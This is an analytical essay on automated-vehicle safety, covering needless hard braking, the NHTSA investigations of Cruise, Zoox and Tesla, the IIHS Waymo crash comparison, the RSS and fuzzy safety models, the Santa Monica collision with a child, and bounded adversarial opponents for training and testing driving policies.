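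Software that notices its mistake and releases the brakes does less damage. If the automated car loses speed Δv over τ seconds and then drives on steadily, a driver who needs ρ seconds to react loses

Δv · (ρ − τ/2) + Δv²/(2b)

meters of his gap, where b is his own braking and τ is no longer than ρ. The first term is the distance lost before he brakes, and the second is what he loses while he slows to the new speed. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² takes 4 m/s off the automated car's speed and costs the driver behind 8 of his 20 meters. A motorcyclist following at 0.44 seconds, the extreme value from the same highway data, has only 6 meters and hits the car.

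### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

NHTSA has investigated unexpected braking by vehicles from three companies. It closed its cases on Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and Zoox after recalls (NHTSA, 2024; NHTSA, 2025). It closed the Tesla case without any action by the company (NHTSA, 2026).

| | Cruise | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Dec 2022 – Aug 2024 | May 2024 – Mar 2025 | Feb 2022 – June 2026 |
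| Vehicles | 1,194 | 258 | 695,000 |
| Events on file | 7,632 hard brakings | 4 collisions | About 25,900 reports |
| Crashes | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| People injured | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Apparent cause | Mixed: prediction, sensing, false dangers ahead | Wrong expectations about other road users | Probably perception |

The Cruise case began with three rear-end collisions in which the car braked hard while a vehicle was approaching quickly from behind. A human safety driver was on board each time. Braking made the threat from behind worse because it brought the two vehicles together sooner. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three reasons for the braking: the software could mispredict the path of a close follower, the sensors lost precision when the follower was very near, or the software responded to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower. Only the first is clearly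 an error about how other people behave. Cruise did not report how many collisions each one caused.

Many of the 7,632 hard brakings may have been necessary, because NHTSA's investigators selected them by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Dividing ten crashes by 7,632 therefore doesn't give the crash risk of an unnecessary stop. All four injuries came from crashes involving a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the fault. It maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, and it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but filed the recall at the agency's request.

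Zoox's errors concerned other people's behavior more directly. Four days after the Las Vegas crash, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up fast behind a Zoox car and crossed from the left to the right side of its lane. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision," in Zoox's words, and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the car. The riders in both crashes had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's opening notice (2024). The agency eventually attributed four collisions partly to Zoox's software, each involving a vulnerable road user. The recall covered two faults, one of which was a reaction to cyclists in or near an adjacent crosswalk (Claims Journal, 2025).

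Zoox changed its software and recorded no repeat of either fault after April 28, 2024. Its preliminary view was that neither was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the injuries minor. The filings don't describe the Cruise or Zoox planner in enough detail to establish whether a formal worst-case check or an ordinary prediction triggered the braking.

A later Zoox recall addressed the opposite error, too little caution. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Zoox software from before April 17, 2025 could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a car edging out of a driveway, and a Zoox car traveling at more than 40 mph might then be unable to avoid it. Zoox's cars had also braked for people who posed no threat, so the company had to make them better at telling these situations apart. Making them uniformly bolder or more cautious would have fixed one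 fault and worsened the other.

Tesla's case was different. NHTSA (2022) opened its investigation after 354 complaints about cars slowing for no apparent reason while a driver-assistance system was on. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane, and often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Part of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with its 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests the cars were detecting objects that weren't there, so no assumption about other drivers' conduct would have helped.

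NHTSA found no collisions and concluded that the slowing hadn't shortened following distances much. The formula above gives largely the same result. In the worst combination, 20 mph lost in one second, a following driver with the same reactions loses about 18 meters. At 108 km/h the average driver is 43 meters back and would have 25 left, but someone following at 0.44 seconds is only 13 meters back and would crash. Tesla drivers could also end the slowing early by pressing the accelerator, which passengers in a driverless car can't do. Reports had fallen to 19 in 2025 after software updates. The agency noted that closing the case doesn't mean it found no defect.

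### Injured test drivers

A hard stop can also hurt people inside the car. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records that companies had submitted to the US workplace safety agency, OSHA. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries for 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event.

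According to Engadget's summary of the findings, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, sudden stops were the most common cause of these injuries, often for debris that didn't exist. Zoox contractors also told TechCrunch that the car's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car abruptly. So some of these injuries come from false detections and some from software shutdowns, and neither has much to do with the planner's assumptions about people.

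The OSHA records are a poor basis for estimating an injury rate. The reporting rules are narrow, so the data is incomplete, and they cover only workers, so injured passengers and motorcyclists don't appear. Nobody has published the matching miles or hours of test driving. The count also doesn't separate needless stops from necessary ones, since braking hard for a child in the road strains a test driver's neck just as badly. The records do show that hard braking injures people even when nothing hits the car, so designers can't assume a false alarm is harmless just because it didn't cause a crash.

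### What rear-end crashes can show

If automated cars often brake without reason, other drivers should run into them more often. The best recent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

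Waymo's cars had 15 rear-end crashes with one other vehicle, and in 13 of them, or 87%, the other driver hit the Waymo. For human drivers as a group that share is always 50%, because every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The 87% looks damning until one divides by the miles driven:

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
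| Car hits the one ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Car gets hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

The share is high mainly because Waymo's cars rarely run into anyone. Over about 50 million miles, average human drivers would have been hit from behind about 22 times, compared with 13 times for Waymo's cars. The interval just includes 1, so the data don't quite rule out that Waymo's cars get hit as often as human-driven cars, but they make it unlikely that Waymo's cars get hit much more often.

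These reductions don't rule out that unnecessary braking causes some crashes. Crashes in which the car was hit from behind fell by 40%, compared with 61% for side-on crashes and 77% for sideswipes. The smaller drop could be because a car has little control over the driver behind it, but needless stops could also be cancelling out part of the benefit of otherwise careful driving. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how each car braked before the impact, why it braked, and how closely the other driver was following.

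Two choices in the study also leave out some relevant crashes. Teoh and colleagues classified any crash involving a motorcyclist as a motorcyclist crash, regardless of how the vehicles collided. A count of rear-end collisions made this way would therefore omit both of the Zoox crashes in April 2024. The researchers also judged 209 of the 262 rear-end crashes reported by all the companies too minor to interest the police. Excluding them makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it removes most of the minor collisions that brief, mistaken braking might cause. The results don't extend to other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures, or to Waymo's more assertive driving since late 2025.

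Knowing who was at fault does not supply this missing information. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the company probably could not have prevented most of them. That is useful evidence about the cars' overall safety. But courts and insurers usually blame the driver behind for a rear-end crash, so a count of who was at fault can miss cases where an automated car stopped when the driver behind had no reason to expect it.

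### What RSS does about hard braking

RSS would have prevented one kind of error in these cases because it never requires a car to brake for a vehicle approaching from behind in the same lane. A car that followed the formula would not have slowed for the motorcycle in San Francisco.

The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which evasion must not cause a second collision, restricts swerves because the car has to check the next lane before entering it. The rule restricts stops much less. Under the model, a car that brakes no harder than the limit b_max has done nothing improper, even if it braked for a shadow.

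Applying the fifth rule strictly to braking would not work either. With the parameters of the earlier example and a two-second response time, RSS requires a driver at 50 km/h to stay 61 meters behind the car ahead. If the automated car could brake hard only when the driver behind had left that much room, it could hardly ever do so in city traffic, even to avoid hitting a child. RSS therefore has to permit hard braking when the driver behind is closer than that. How often the car brakes unnecessarily depends on its perception and on how cautiously the RSS parameters are set.

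### Braking by degrees

RSS also works like a switch. One meter outside the safe distance the car may do as it likes, and one meter inside it must brake at b_min or harder. The fuzzy safety model, which Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed, replaces the switch with a scale. It is one of the two model drivers in UN Regulation 157. ("Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true.)

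The model asks two questions about the vehicle ahead. One assumes that its driver may brake hard to a stop at any moment, much as RSS does. From this the model computes a gap d_safe, at which comfortable braking would be enough, and a shorter gap d_unsafe, at which only the hardest braking would be. Between these two gaps the simulated driver brakes at

b_comf · (d_safe − d)/(d_safe − d_unsafe)

where d is the actual gap and b_comf is comfortable braking. At or below d_unsafe it brakes at the full comfortable rate, but no harder on this ground alone. The other question is whether the vehicles will collide if the one ahead simply keeps its present speed. Only if comfortable braking could no longer prevent that does the model go beyond b_comf, up to its maximum.

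In the earlier cut-in example, a van moves over at 20 m/s in front of a car doing 30 m/s. Suitable illustrative values are a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², hardest braking of 6 m/s², and possible braking by the van of 7 m/s². Leaving out small margins, these give a d_safe of 106 meters and a d_unsafe of 69. If the van comes in 88 meters ahead, the fuzzy model brakes at about 2 m/s². RSS, with the earlier parameters, requires a gap of 90 meters, so the car must brake at 5 m/s² or more, but only for a moment, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows. The fuzzy model brakes harder than 4 m/s² only when the gap is under 20 meters.

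In effect the model uses two adversary sets. It takes mild precautions against a wide set, in which the van might suddenly stop, and brakes hard only for dangers in a narrow set, in which the van just carries on. The driver behind sees brake lights early and can match the deceleration, and if the danger never arises, he has lost only a few meters.

Simulations suggest that RSS and the fuzzy model handle cut-ins much better than a driver who waits until danger is established. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) simulated 3,620 cut-ins, in which a driver model based on Regulation 157's basic requirements collided 349 times and RSS 266 times. In some of these collisions, the other car drove into the side of the automated one, which braking can't always prevent. The difference in near misses was far larger. The regulation-based model failed a test based on time to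 collision in 2,249 runs, and RSS in 157. The fuzzy model, like RSS, reacted earlier and failed much less often than the regulation-based one.

RSS, the more cautious of the two models, avoids somewhat more collisions than the fuzzy model. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated road users to cause collisions that a careful driver could have avoided, and checked which model drivers would have avoided each one. In scenes based on recorded city traffic, the fuzzy model avoided 88.7% of the collisions and RSS 97.1%, although the training had favored collisions that the fuzzy model could avoid. At roundabouts, the fuzzy model avoided only 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the curved paths and sideways conflicts there, which leave few options for a driver who can only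 brake in a straight line.

These scores cover only the conflict with the chosen opponent and don't measure how many drivers behind would have hit the simulated car. The main argument for graded braking therefore still depends on calculations of following gaps.

### Counting the driver behind

In practice, NHTSA already treats following drivers as people an automated car must protect. Although these drivers have a legal duty to keep their distance, the agency treated needless hard braking as grounds for a recall at both Cruise and Zoox. This seems right, because a rule that only assigns blame does not favor a gentle stop over a violent one when both would avoid the cyclist, and riders who hit the back of a car tend to be hurt worse than the people inside it.

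The planner can limit its own braking to account for the driver behind. In the example at 50 km/h, that limit was 4.8 m/s². Stopping at this rate takes 20 meters instead of the 12 needed at 8 m/s², so the automated car has to start braking about 0.6 seconds earlier. This makes up for the difference between the other driver's two-second reaction time and his 1.42-second gap. A planner that measures the gap behind it can work out how early to start braking, and when the car is being tailgated, it should drive past the crosswalk more slowly rather than rely on braking harder there.

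Sometimes there is no such time, because the cyclist turns toward the lane when only a hard stop could save her. The planner then has to weigh one person's risk against another's. Let p be the probability that she will really enter the lane and that the car will hit her unless it brakes hard, and q the probability that a hard stop leads to a crash from behind. If H_front and H_rear stand for how bad each collision would be, a hard stop does less expected harm when

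p · H_front > q · H_rear

When nobody is behind the car, q is zero and even a slight suspicion justifies the stop. But q may be close to 1 if a motorcyclist is following 6 meters behind. If both collisions would be equally bad, the car should then brake hard only if it is almost sure of the threat. Until then, it can brake as hard as the motorcyclist can match, which also reduces the speed of any collision with the cyclist.

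The car no longer has a guarantee against everything the cyclist might do, and it now needs an estimate of p, which worst-case methods were meant to make unnecessary. But keeping the guarantee would only have moved the danger from the cyclist to the person behind the car.

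## What protects people when someone behaves unreasonably?

Every guarantee described so far holds only while other road users behave within its adversary set, and people do run red lights, cut in and dash into the road. This is the main objection to planning for bounded behavior.

Defenders of bounded assumptions can answer this question in three ways. They can point out that whoever broke the rules is responsible for the crash, require the car to do its best to avoid the crash anyway, or have the car stop trusting a road user who visibly breaks a rule. The protection each answer gives is easiest to see in a single case.

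### A driver runs a red light

The ego vehicle approaches an intersection at 50 km/h on a green light. A driver on the cross street, also doing 50 km/h, comes into view from behind a parked truck and isn't slowing for his red light. Each car is 28 meters from where their paths cross, so they will collide in two seconds if neither brakes.

Under RSS, the green light gives the ego vehicle priority, and the other driver has to brake once he can only just stop before its path. With the parameters of the earlier examples, he needs 31 meters to stop, so the situation became dangerous about 0.2 seconds before he came into view. He then has half a second to respond. If he still doesn't brake, he is responsible for the collision. This is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but it doesn't slow either car. Fear of blame may make drivers more careful in general, but it didn't make this driver brake.

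Mobileye's researchers did not want to leave it there. In the first version of their paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used almost the same case to explain that RSS is not a model of legal blame. If the automated car has time to stop for someone running a red light, it must stop, and if it fails to, it shares the responsibility. The last version turns this into a duty to carry out an evasive maneuver, if there is one that meets these conditions:

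- It avoids the collision, assuming the other driver carries on as he is, and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous.
- It starts in a way that is compatible with the car's proper response to everyone else.
- It stays within the model's limits on braking, acceleration and swerving.

The example has such a maneuver. After half a second of reaction time, the ego vehicle has 21 meters left and can stop just short of the other car's path by braking at 4.6 m/s². The average following driver in the previous section's example could respond safely to braking of up to 4.8 m/s².

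But the duty begins only when the other driver has failed to respond properly, and he has until 1.7 seconds before the collision to respond. A car that waits until then has to brake at 5.6 m/s², and the driver behind hits it at about 25 km/h. The table shows how quickly the options run out, assuming the stop line is 5 meters before the ego vehicle's path.

| The ego vehicle reacts when the other driver | Time left | Braking needed to stop short |
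|---|---|---|
| Comes into view without slowing | 2.0 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| Has used up his response time under RSS | 1.7 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| Can't stop at the line even at 8 m/s² | 1.2 s | 9.5 m/s² |
| Crosses the stop line | 0.4 s | Too late to brake |

RSS allows the ego vehicle to brake earlier than it must, so a careful designer can avoid this problem. The definition has two other gaps. First, it assumes the other driver won't change what he is doing. Instead of stopping, the ego vehicle could brake at 3.8 m/s² and pass just behind him, but if he notices the danger and stops in the middle of the intersection, it may drive into his side. Second, the definition requires a maneuver only if one would avoid the collision, so read literally, it doesn't oblige a car to brake merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The Mobileye team write of "best effort", so they presumably didn't intend this,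 and any sensible engineer would have the car brake. A regulator who copied the definition into law would need to add a duty to reduce harm.

The remaining option is to widen the adversary set, as the Munich method does when it stops assuming that a road user will follow a rule he has already broken. The last line of the table shows that this can come too late. A driver breaks the red-light rule only when he crosses the stop line, and by then the ego vehicle has less time left than it needs to react. Dropping the rule earlier, as soon as he is physically unable to stop before the line, is better, but the ego vehicle still hits him at about 20 km/h.

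So the ego vehicle has to act on signs that a violation is coming, as courts expect of human drivers. These signs are ambiguous. Two seconds before the collision, the other driver could still stop at the line by braking at 4.2 m/s², and some people do brake that late. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for every driver who does, it causes the rear-end crashes described in the previous section. It makes more sense to start braking gently when the other driver comes into view and to brake harder if he keeps coming.

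None of this is enough if he comes into view only one second before the collision, because the ego vehicle's approach speed then matters more than anything it does afterward. It has 7 meters left after its reaction time, and even braking at 8 m/s², it is still doing 33 km/h when it reaches his path. It could have stopped in time only if it had approached at 29 km/h or less.

### The Santa Monica collision

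On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed "at a rapid pace" behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV. The car braked but struck her with the right side of its front. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

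The car was traveling well below the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 meters) earlier.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

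Estimating how much later the modeled human braked gives a rough check on these figures. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the Waymo car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph reduced the modeled human's by only 17² − 14² = 93. If both braked at 8 m/s², the human started braking about 2 meters later, which is a quarter of a second at 17 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the earlier braking made the impact much less severe.

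The same calculation shows how little more was needed. Braking that takes 253 off the square of a car's speed brings it to a complete stop from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. If the car had still been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would probably have stopped without touching her. (The margin is thin and the published speeds are rounded, so this is not certain.)

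Waymo's comparison can't show whether a careful person would have driven more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. In the company's published comparisons of this kind, the modeled driver starts with the automated car's own speed and position, so they test only how well the car reacts to a danger.

### Was the child reasonably foreseeable?

It is hard to argue that a driver could not have expected the girl. Children were arriving at school, and parents were letting them out of cars. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. According to the police, the girl crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard. That may matter for responsibility, but drivers near a school should expect children to take the shortest way there. The Austrian courts probably would not have let a driver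 rely on a nine-year-old to follow the rules there.

The speed this requires is harder to determine because it depends on how fast the hidden child might move. Suppose she comes into view 1.5 meters from the car's path (an illustrative figure, since the NTSB hasn't published the real one) and reaches the path T seconds later. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the condition from the opening example gives a top speed of 16(T − 0.5) meters per second. Like that example, this calculation ignores the car's length.

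| Assumed pace of the hidden child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (average walk) | 1.0 s | 18 mph |
| 2 m/s | 0.75 s | 9 mph |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 4 mph |
| 3 m/s | 0.5 s | None |

On these figures, 17 mph is safe only if hidden children walk rather than run. Waymo didn't explain in its statement what its software assumes about hidden children. A planner that allowed for every child who might run out could never pass the queue, so some limit is unavoidable even here. But allowing for a pace of 2 m/s would have added only about 12 seconds per 100 meters of queue, which seems an acceptable delay outside a school at that hour.

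RSS could express such a limit, although by default it lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump out.

The federal inquiries concern the same choice. NHTSA, the safety regulator, opened an investigation of an estimated 3,067 vehicles on January 28. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how the system is meant to drive in and around school zones, and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a finding. In early September 2026, the NTSB said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation, and it had not determined the probable cause.

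Lawmakers have already made this choice for school buses. Drivers must stop for a bus with its stop arms out, so nobody has to estimate how fast a child might run. The rule helps only if the car follows it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, eleven days before the Santa Monica crash. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote employee whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. More cautious assumptions about children would not have corrected that answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations.

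### The case against judging safety by blame

The most developed criticism of relying on blame comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that the law should hold a "computer driver" to the same standard of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. Under this standard, which they had already set out in *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), the car must take at least as much care as an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. AutoVision News reports that Koopman also asked lawmakers to give computer drivers a duty of care toward other road users.

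A competent driver knows that other people speed, roll through stop signs, enter intersections just after the light turns red, and cross the street away from crosswalks. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to expect all of these mistakes too.

One example is based on a real robotaxi crash. At night, a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding. The car was in a turn-only lane, so the robotaxi's software calculated that the car would have to slow down and turn. The car did neither. When the software detected that its plan had failed, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in the car's lane, where the two collided. The other driver had broken two rules, but the robotaxi could have waited for the car to pass.

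Koopman (2024) makes a similar argument about the crash that led to Cruise's suspension in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and she ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. In his view, it was easy to predict that the other car would hit her, and the robotaxi should arguably have become more cautious instead of accelerating toward the crosswalk. A model that checks only whether the robotaxi broke a rule would miss this.

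The criticism applies more to some uses of RSS than to the model as a whole. RSS is also based on the duty of care, and it requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it can. But this duty starts late. Before then, a car with priority may drive normally, even if slowing down a little would prevent many crashes with almost no delay. If a company then counts only the crashes for which its cars were responsible, it has no reason to look for such improvements. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars do better than human drivers both in the crashes they cause and in all crashes regardless of fault.

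They also object to shifting risk from one group to another. They suggest that a fleet that halved deaths might still be unacceptable if everyone it harmed was a child getting on or off a school bus. The table of walking speeds shows how an ordinary design choice could shift risk this way. If engineers assume that hidden children walk at 1.5 m/s rather than 2 m/s, the car can go twice as fast. This saves the passengers a few seconds, but any added risk falls on children who had no say in the choice.

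Whether this counts as a transfer of risk in Koopman and Widen's sense depends on how people drive now. If human drivers pass the same queue at 20 mph and react more slowly, an automated car at 17 mph makes the children safer than they were. But a lower speed would make them safer still, with very little downside. Human driving should therefore set only the minimum standard, and a company that meets it should still have to explain why it didn't choose a lower speed.

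The reasonable-driver standard doesn't set that speed either, because a jury applies it only after a crash. It can also be too lenient for a computer. An attentive person might have hit the girl in Santa Monica at 14 mph without being negligent, but a car that does better than that person may still have been able to avoid her.

### What the fleet's crash record can show

Defenders of automated cars can reply that the cars already crash much less often than people do. The best independent evidence is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study whose rear-end crash figures appeared in the previous section. Teoh and colleagues report 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars and 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Engadget incorrectly put the reduction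 at roughly 65% and dated it to last year.

The study counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so it provides one of the two comparisons that Koopman and Widen ask for. The result is also large enough that moderate errors in the data wouldn't reverse it. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. That figure somewhat overstates Waymo's advantage because robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to get hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo's overall crash rate also varied by city. It was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

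Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that the study shows why people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not by isolated incidents. That is the right way to judge whether Waymo's cars are safer overall than average drivers. But a crash average provides very little evidence about whether any particular assumption is sound, such as how fast a hidden child might run.

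One reason is that such situations make up a tiny part of all driving. Suppose that one mile in a thousand takes a car past a school at drop-off time. That would be 50,000 of the study's 50 million miles, and human drivers would have about 0.2 crashes over that distance at their average rate. If Waymo's cars crashed ten times as often there, they would have about two crashes. Adding those to the 64 in the study would lower the overall reduction in crashes by about one percentage point, so a serious mistake about children near schools could go unnoticed in the average.

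The rarest and worst outcomes are even harder to measure. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have a 51% chance of covering 50 million miles without a death. Mobileye's researchers used the same kind of calculation to argue against relying on statistics at all. They also doubted that people would accept the death of a small child because the cars had half as many accidents as human drivers. On this point they agree with their critics.

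An average crash rate also depends on more than the car's assumptions about other people. Some human drivers in the comparison are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's cars avoid those problems, so they could easily have fewer crashes than average even if some of their assumptions were poor. To test an assumption directly, a company would have to record how often people exceed it, including when nobody gets hurt. Near schools, that means measuring how fast children come out from between stopped cars, even when no robotaxi is close enough to hit them.

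## Do the same limits work for training, testing and other AI systems?

Dangerous encounters on the road are too rare to provide enough training or testing for a driving system, so developers also use simulators in which a program steers one of the other vehicles to make the ego vehicle crash. That program needs limits too, because if it is rewarded only for collisions, it soon learns attacks that no driver could avoid, such as swerving from the next lane straight into the ego vehicle's side.

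### The training game

In reinforcement learning, a driving policy earns points for making progress and loses many points for a collision. Let J be its average total score, θ the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and ψ the adjustable numbers inside the opponent. Adversarial training then looks for

max_θ min_{ψ ∈ Ψ} J(θ, ψ)

In adversarial training, an opponent searches for the behavior that most lowers the driving policy's score, the policy adjusts to raise the score again, and the two steps repeat. The designer chooses the set of permitted opponents, Ψ. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which presents a training system called ADV-0, defines Ψ as all opponents whose behavior is physically plausible. That is close to the full worst case, in which a surrounded car has no safe action.

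*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the car crashes whatever it does during training, every action earns the same large penalty, so the score doesn't show which action was better. The policy can then improve its score only by avoiding the places where attacks happen.

Suppose a car at a junction scores 2 points for waiting and 10 for going, and loses 100 in a crash. If the opponent makes an unavoidable attack in a fraction p of the training runs, going scores 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, which beats waiting only if p is below about 7%. An opponent that attacks in a fifth of the runs therefore teaches the car to wait forever, even if real drivers do this only once in a million encounters. But if the attack leaves a way out, and a car that finds it still earns 6 points, going is always better than waiting, so the policy can learn to go and to react to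 the other car.

Attacks in training can be far more common than one in five. In Mei and colleagues' system, the program creates a new attack in 90% of runs from the halfway point onward.

### Opponents that leave a way out

In *FREA*, an earlier attempt to restrict the opponent, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) used the Hamilton-Jacobi approach to estimate the situations from which a car can still keep a set distance from everyone else. A neural network learned this "largest feasible region" from recorded simulator drives, which avoids the heavy computation needed to calculate it on a grid. Training rewards the opponent for threatening the car only while the current situation and the next one both lie inside the region. Otherwise, it rewards the opponent for bringing the car back inside.

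At the intersections of one simulated town, a driving program called Expert crashed in 5% of the runs against this restricted opponent. It crashed in 37.5% against a similar opponent without the limit, and in 77% against an older method called KING. Near misses with the restricted opponent were still more frequent than in the simulator's standard traffic, so the limit had not made it harmless.

The limit also made test results less dependent on how the opponent had trained. Without it, a second driving program, PlanT, crashed in 61% of runs when the opponent had trained against Expert and 45% when the opponent had trained against PlanT itself. With the limit, the figures were 10% and 9%. Developers need this consistency to compare driving systems.

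However, by Chen and colleagues' own measure, the share of infeasible situations in that town fell only from 35.6% to 31.1% with the restriction. The estimated region also changed with the training settings, and the opponents tended to break traffic rules. "Reasonable" also has a different meaning in FREA than in RSS or in court. RSS limits what others may do, whereas FREA limits the opponent to whatever the ego vehicle can survive, so a driver who deliberately tries to ram the car, slowly and from far away, counts as reasonable.

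Mei and colleagues checked each attack by letting an expert program drive the ego vehicle. They counted the attack as solvable if the expert didn't crash and completed at least 85% of the route. They then retrained the opponent on pairs of attacks, usually one solvable and one unsolvable, so that it produced solvable attacks more often. The number of unsolvable attacks fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The attacks still came just as close to a collision, with an average shortest time to collision of about 0.58 seconds before and after retraining.

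This check is too generous in one respect, because the expert knows in advance what every other vehicle will do. Suppose a car just ahead will pull either left or right when it is too late to brake. Someone who knew which way it was going could pass on the other side, so each move counts as solvable. A real driver has to choose a side before finding out, and no single policy avoids both moves. The check is too strict in another respect, because it counts an attack as unsolvable if only a swerve could escape it. The expert responds only by braking or, if the danger comes from behind, by speeding up.

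ADV-0 adds a softer limit. The ideal opponent in its theory chooses a behavior y with a probability proportional to

P(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ)

where P(y) is how likely the behavior is in normal traffic and J(y) is the score it leaves the ego vehicle. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how far the opponent may stray from normal traffic. Take a rough cut-in that one driver in ten makes and that leaves the car with −1 point, and a ramming attack that one in 100,000 makes and that leaves it with −10. At τ = 2, the opponent chooses the cut-in about 110 times as often as the ramming attack. At τ = 0.5, it chooses the ramming attack about 6,600 times as often as the cut-in. Nothing that people do is ever completely excluded, but somebody still has to choose τ, and that choice decides how much unreasonable behavior the car practices against.

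### Failures that a better driver would avoid

For testing, the most useful crashes are those that reveal a fault in the tested system. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for encounters that are physically solvable but that the tested policy fails, a range it calls the "boundary band". It calculates two scores at every moment. The first estimates whether a crash is still physically avoidable, using RSS distances recalculated for instant reactions and the hardest possible braking and adjusted for steering. The second estimates how close the tested car is to crashing.

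The opponent learns to raise the risk of a crash while keeping the encounter solvable. Whenever the first score drops below a threshold, or is about to, the opponent is trained only to make the encounter solvable again. Ruan and colleagues check the score at every moment because many harmless moments could outweigh a few impossible ones in an average over the whole run.

Three simple driving policies crashed in 89% of the resulting scenes, compared with 83% for ChatScene, the next best of seven other methods. But those policies receive only four numbers about their surroundings, one of which indicates only whether a vehicle is in front. More capable systems crashed much less often. In left turns across oncoming traffic, the simulator's own autopilot crashed in 11% of the scenes and two learned planners in 15% and 16%. In scenes generated by KING, the same three systems crashed 9%, 0% and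 4% of the time, so the new method found failures in the two learned planners that KING mostly missed.

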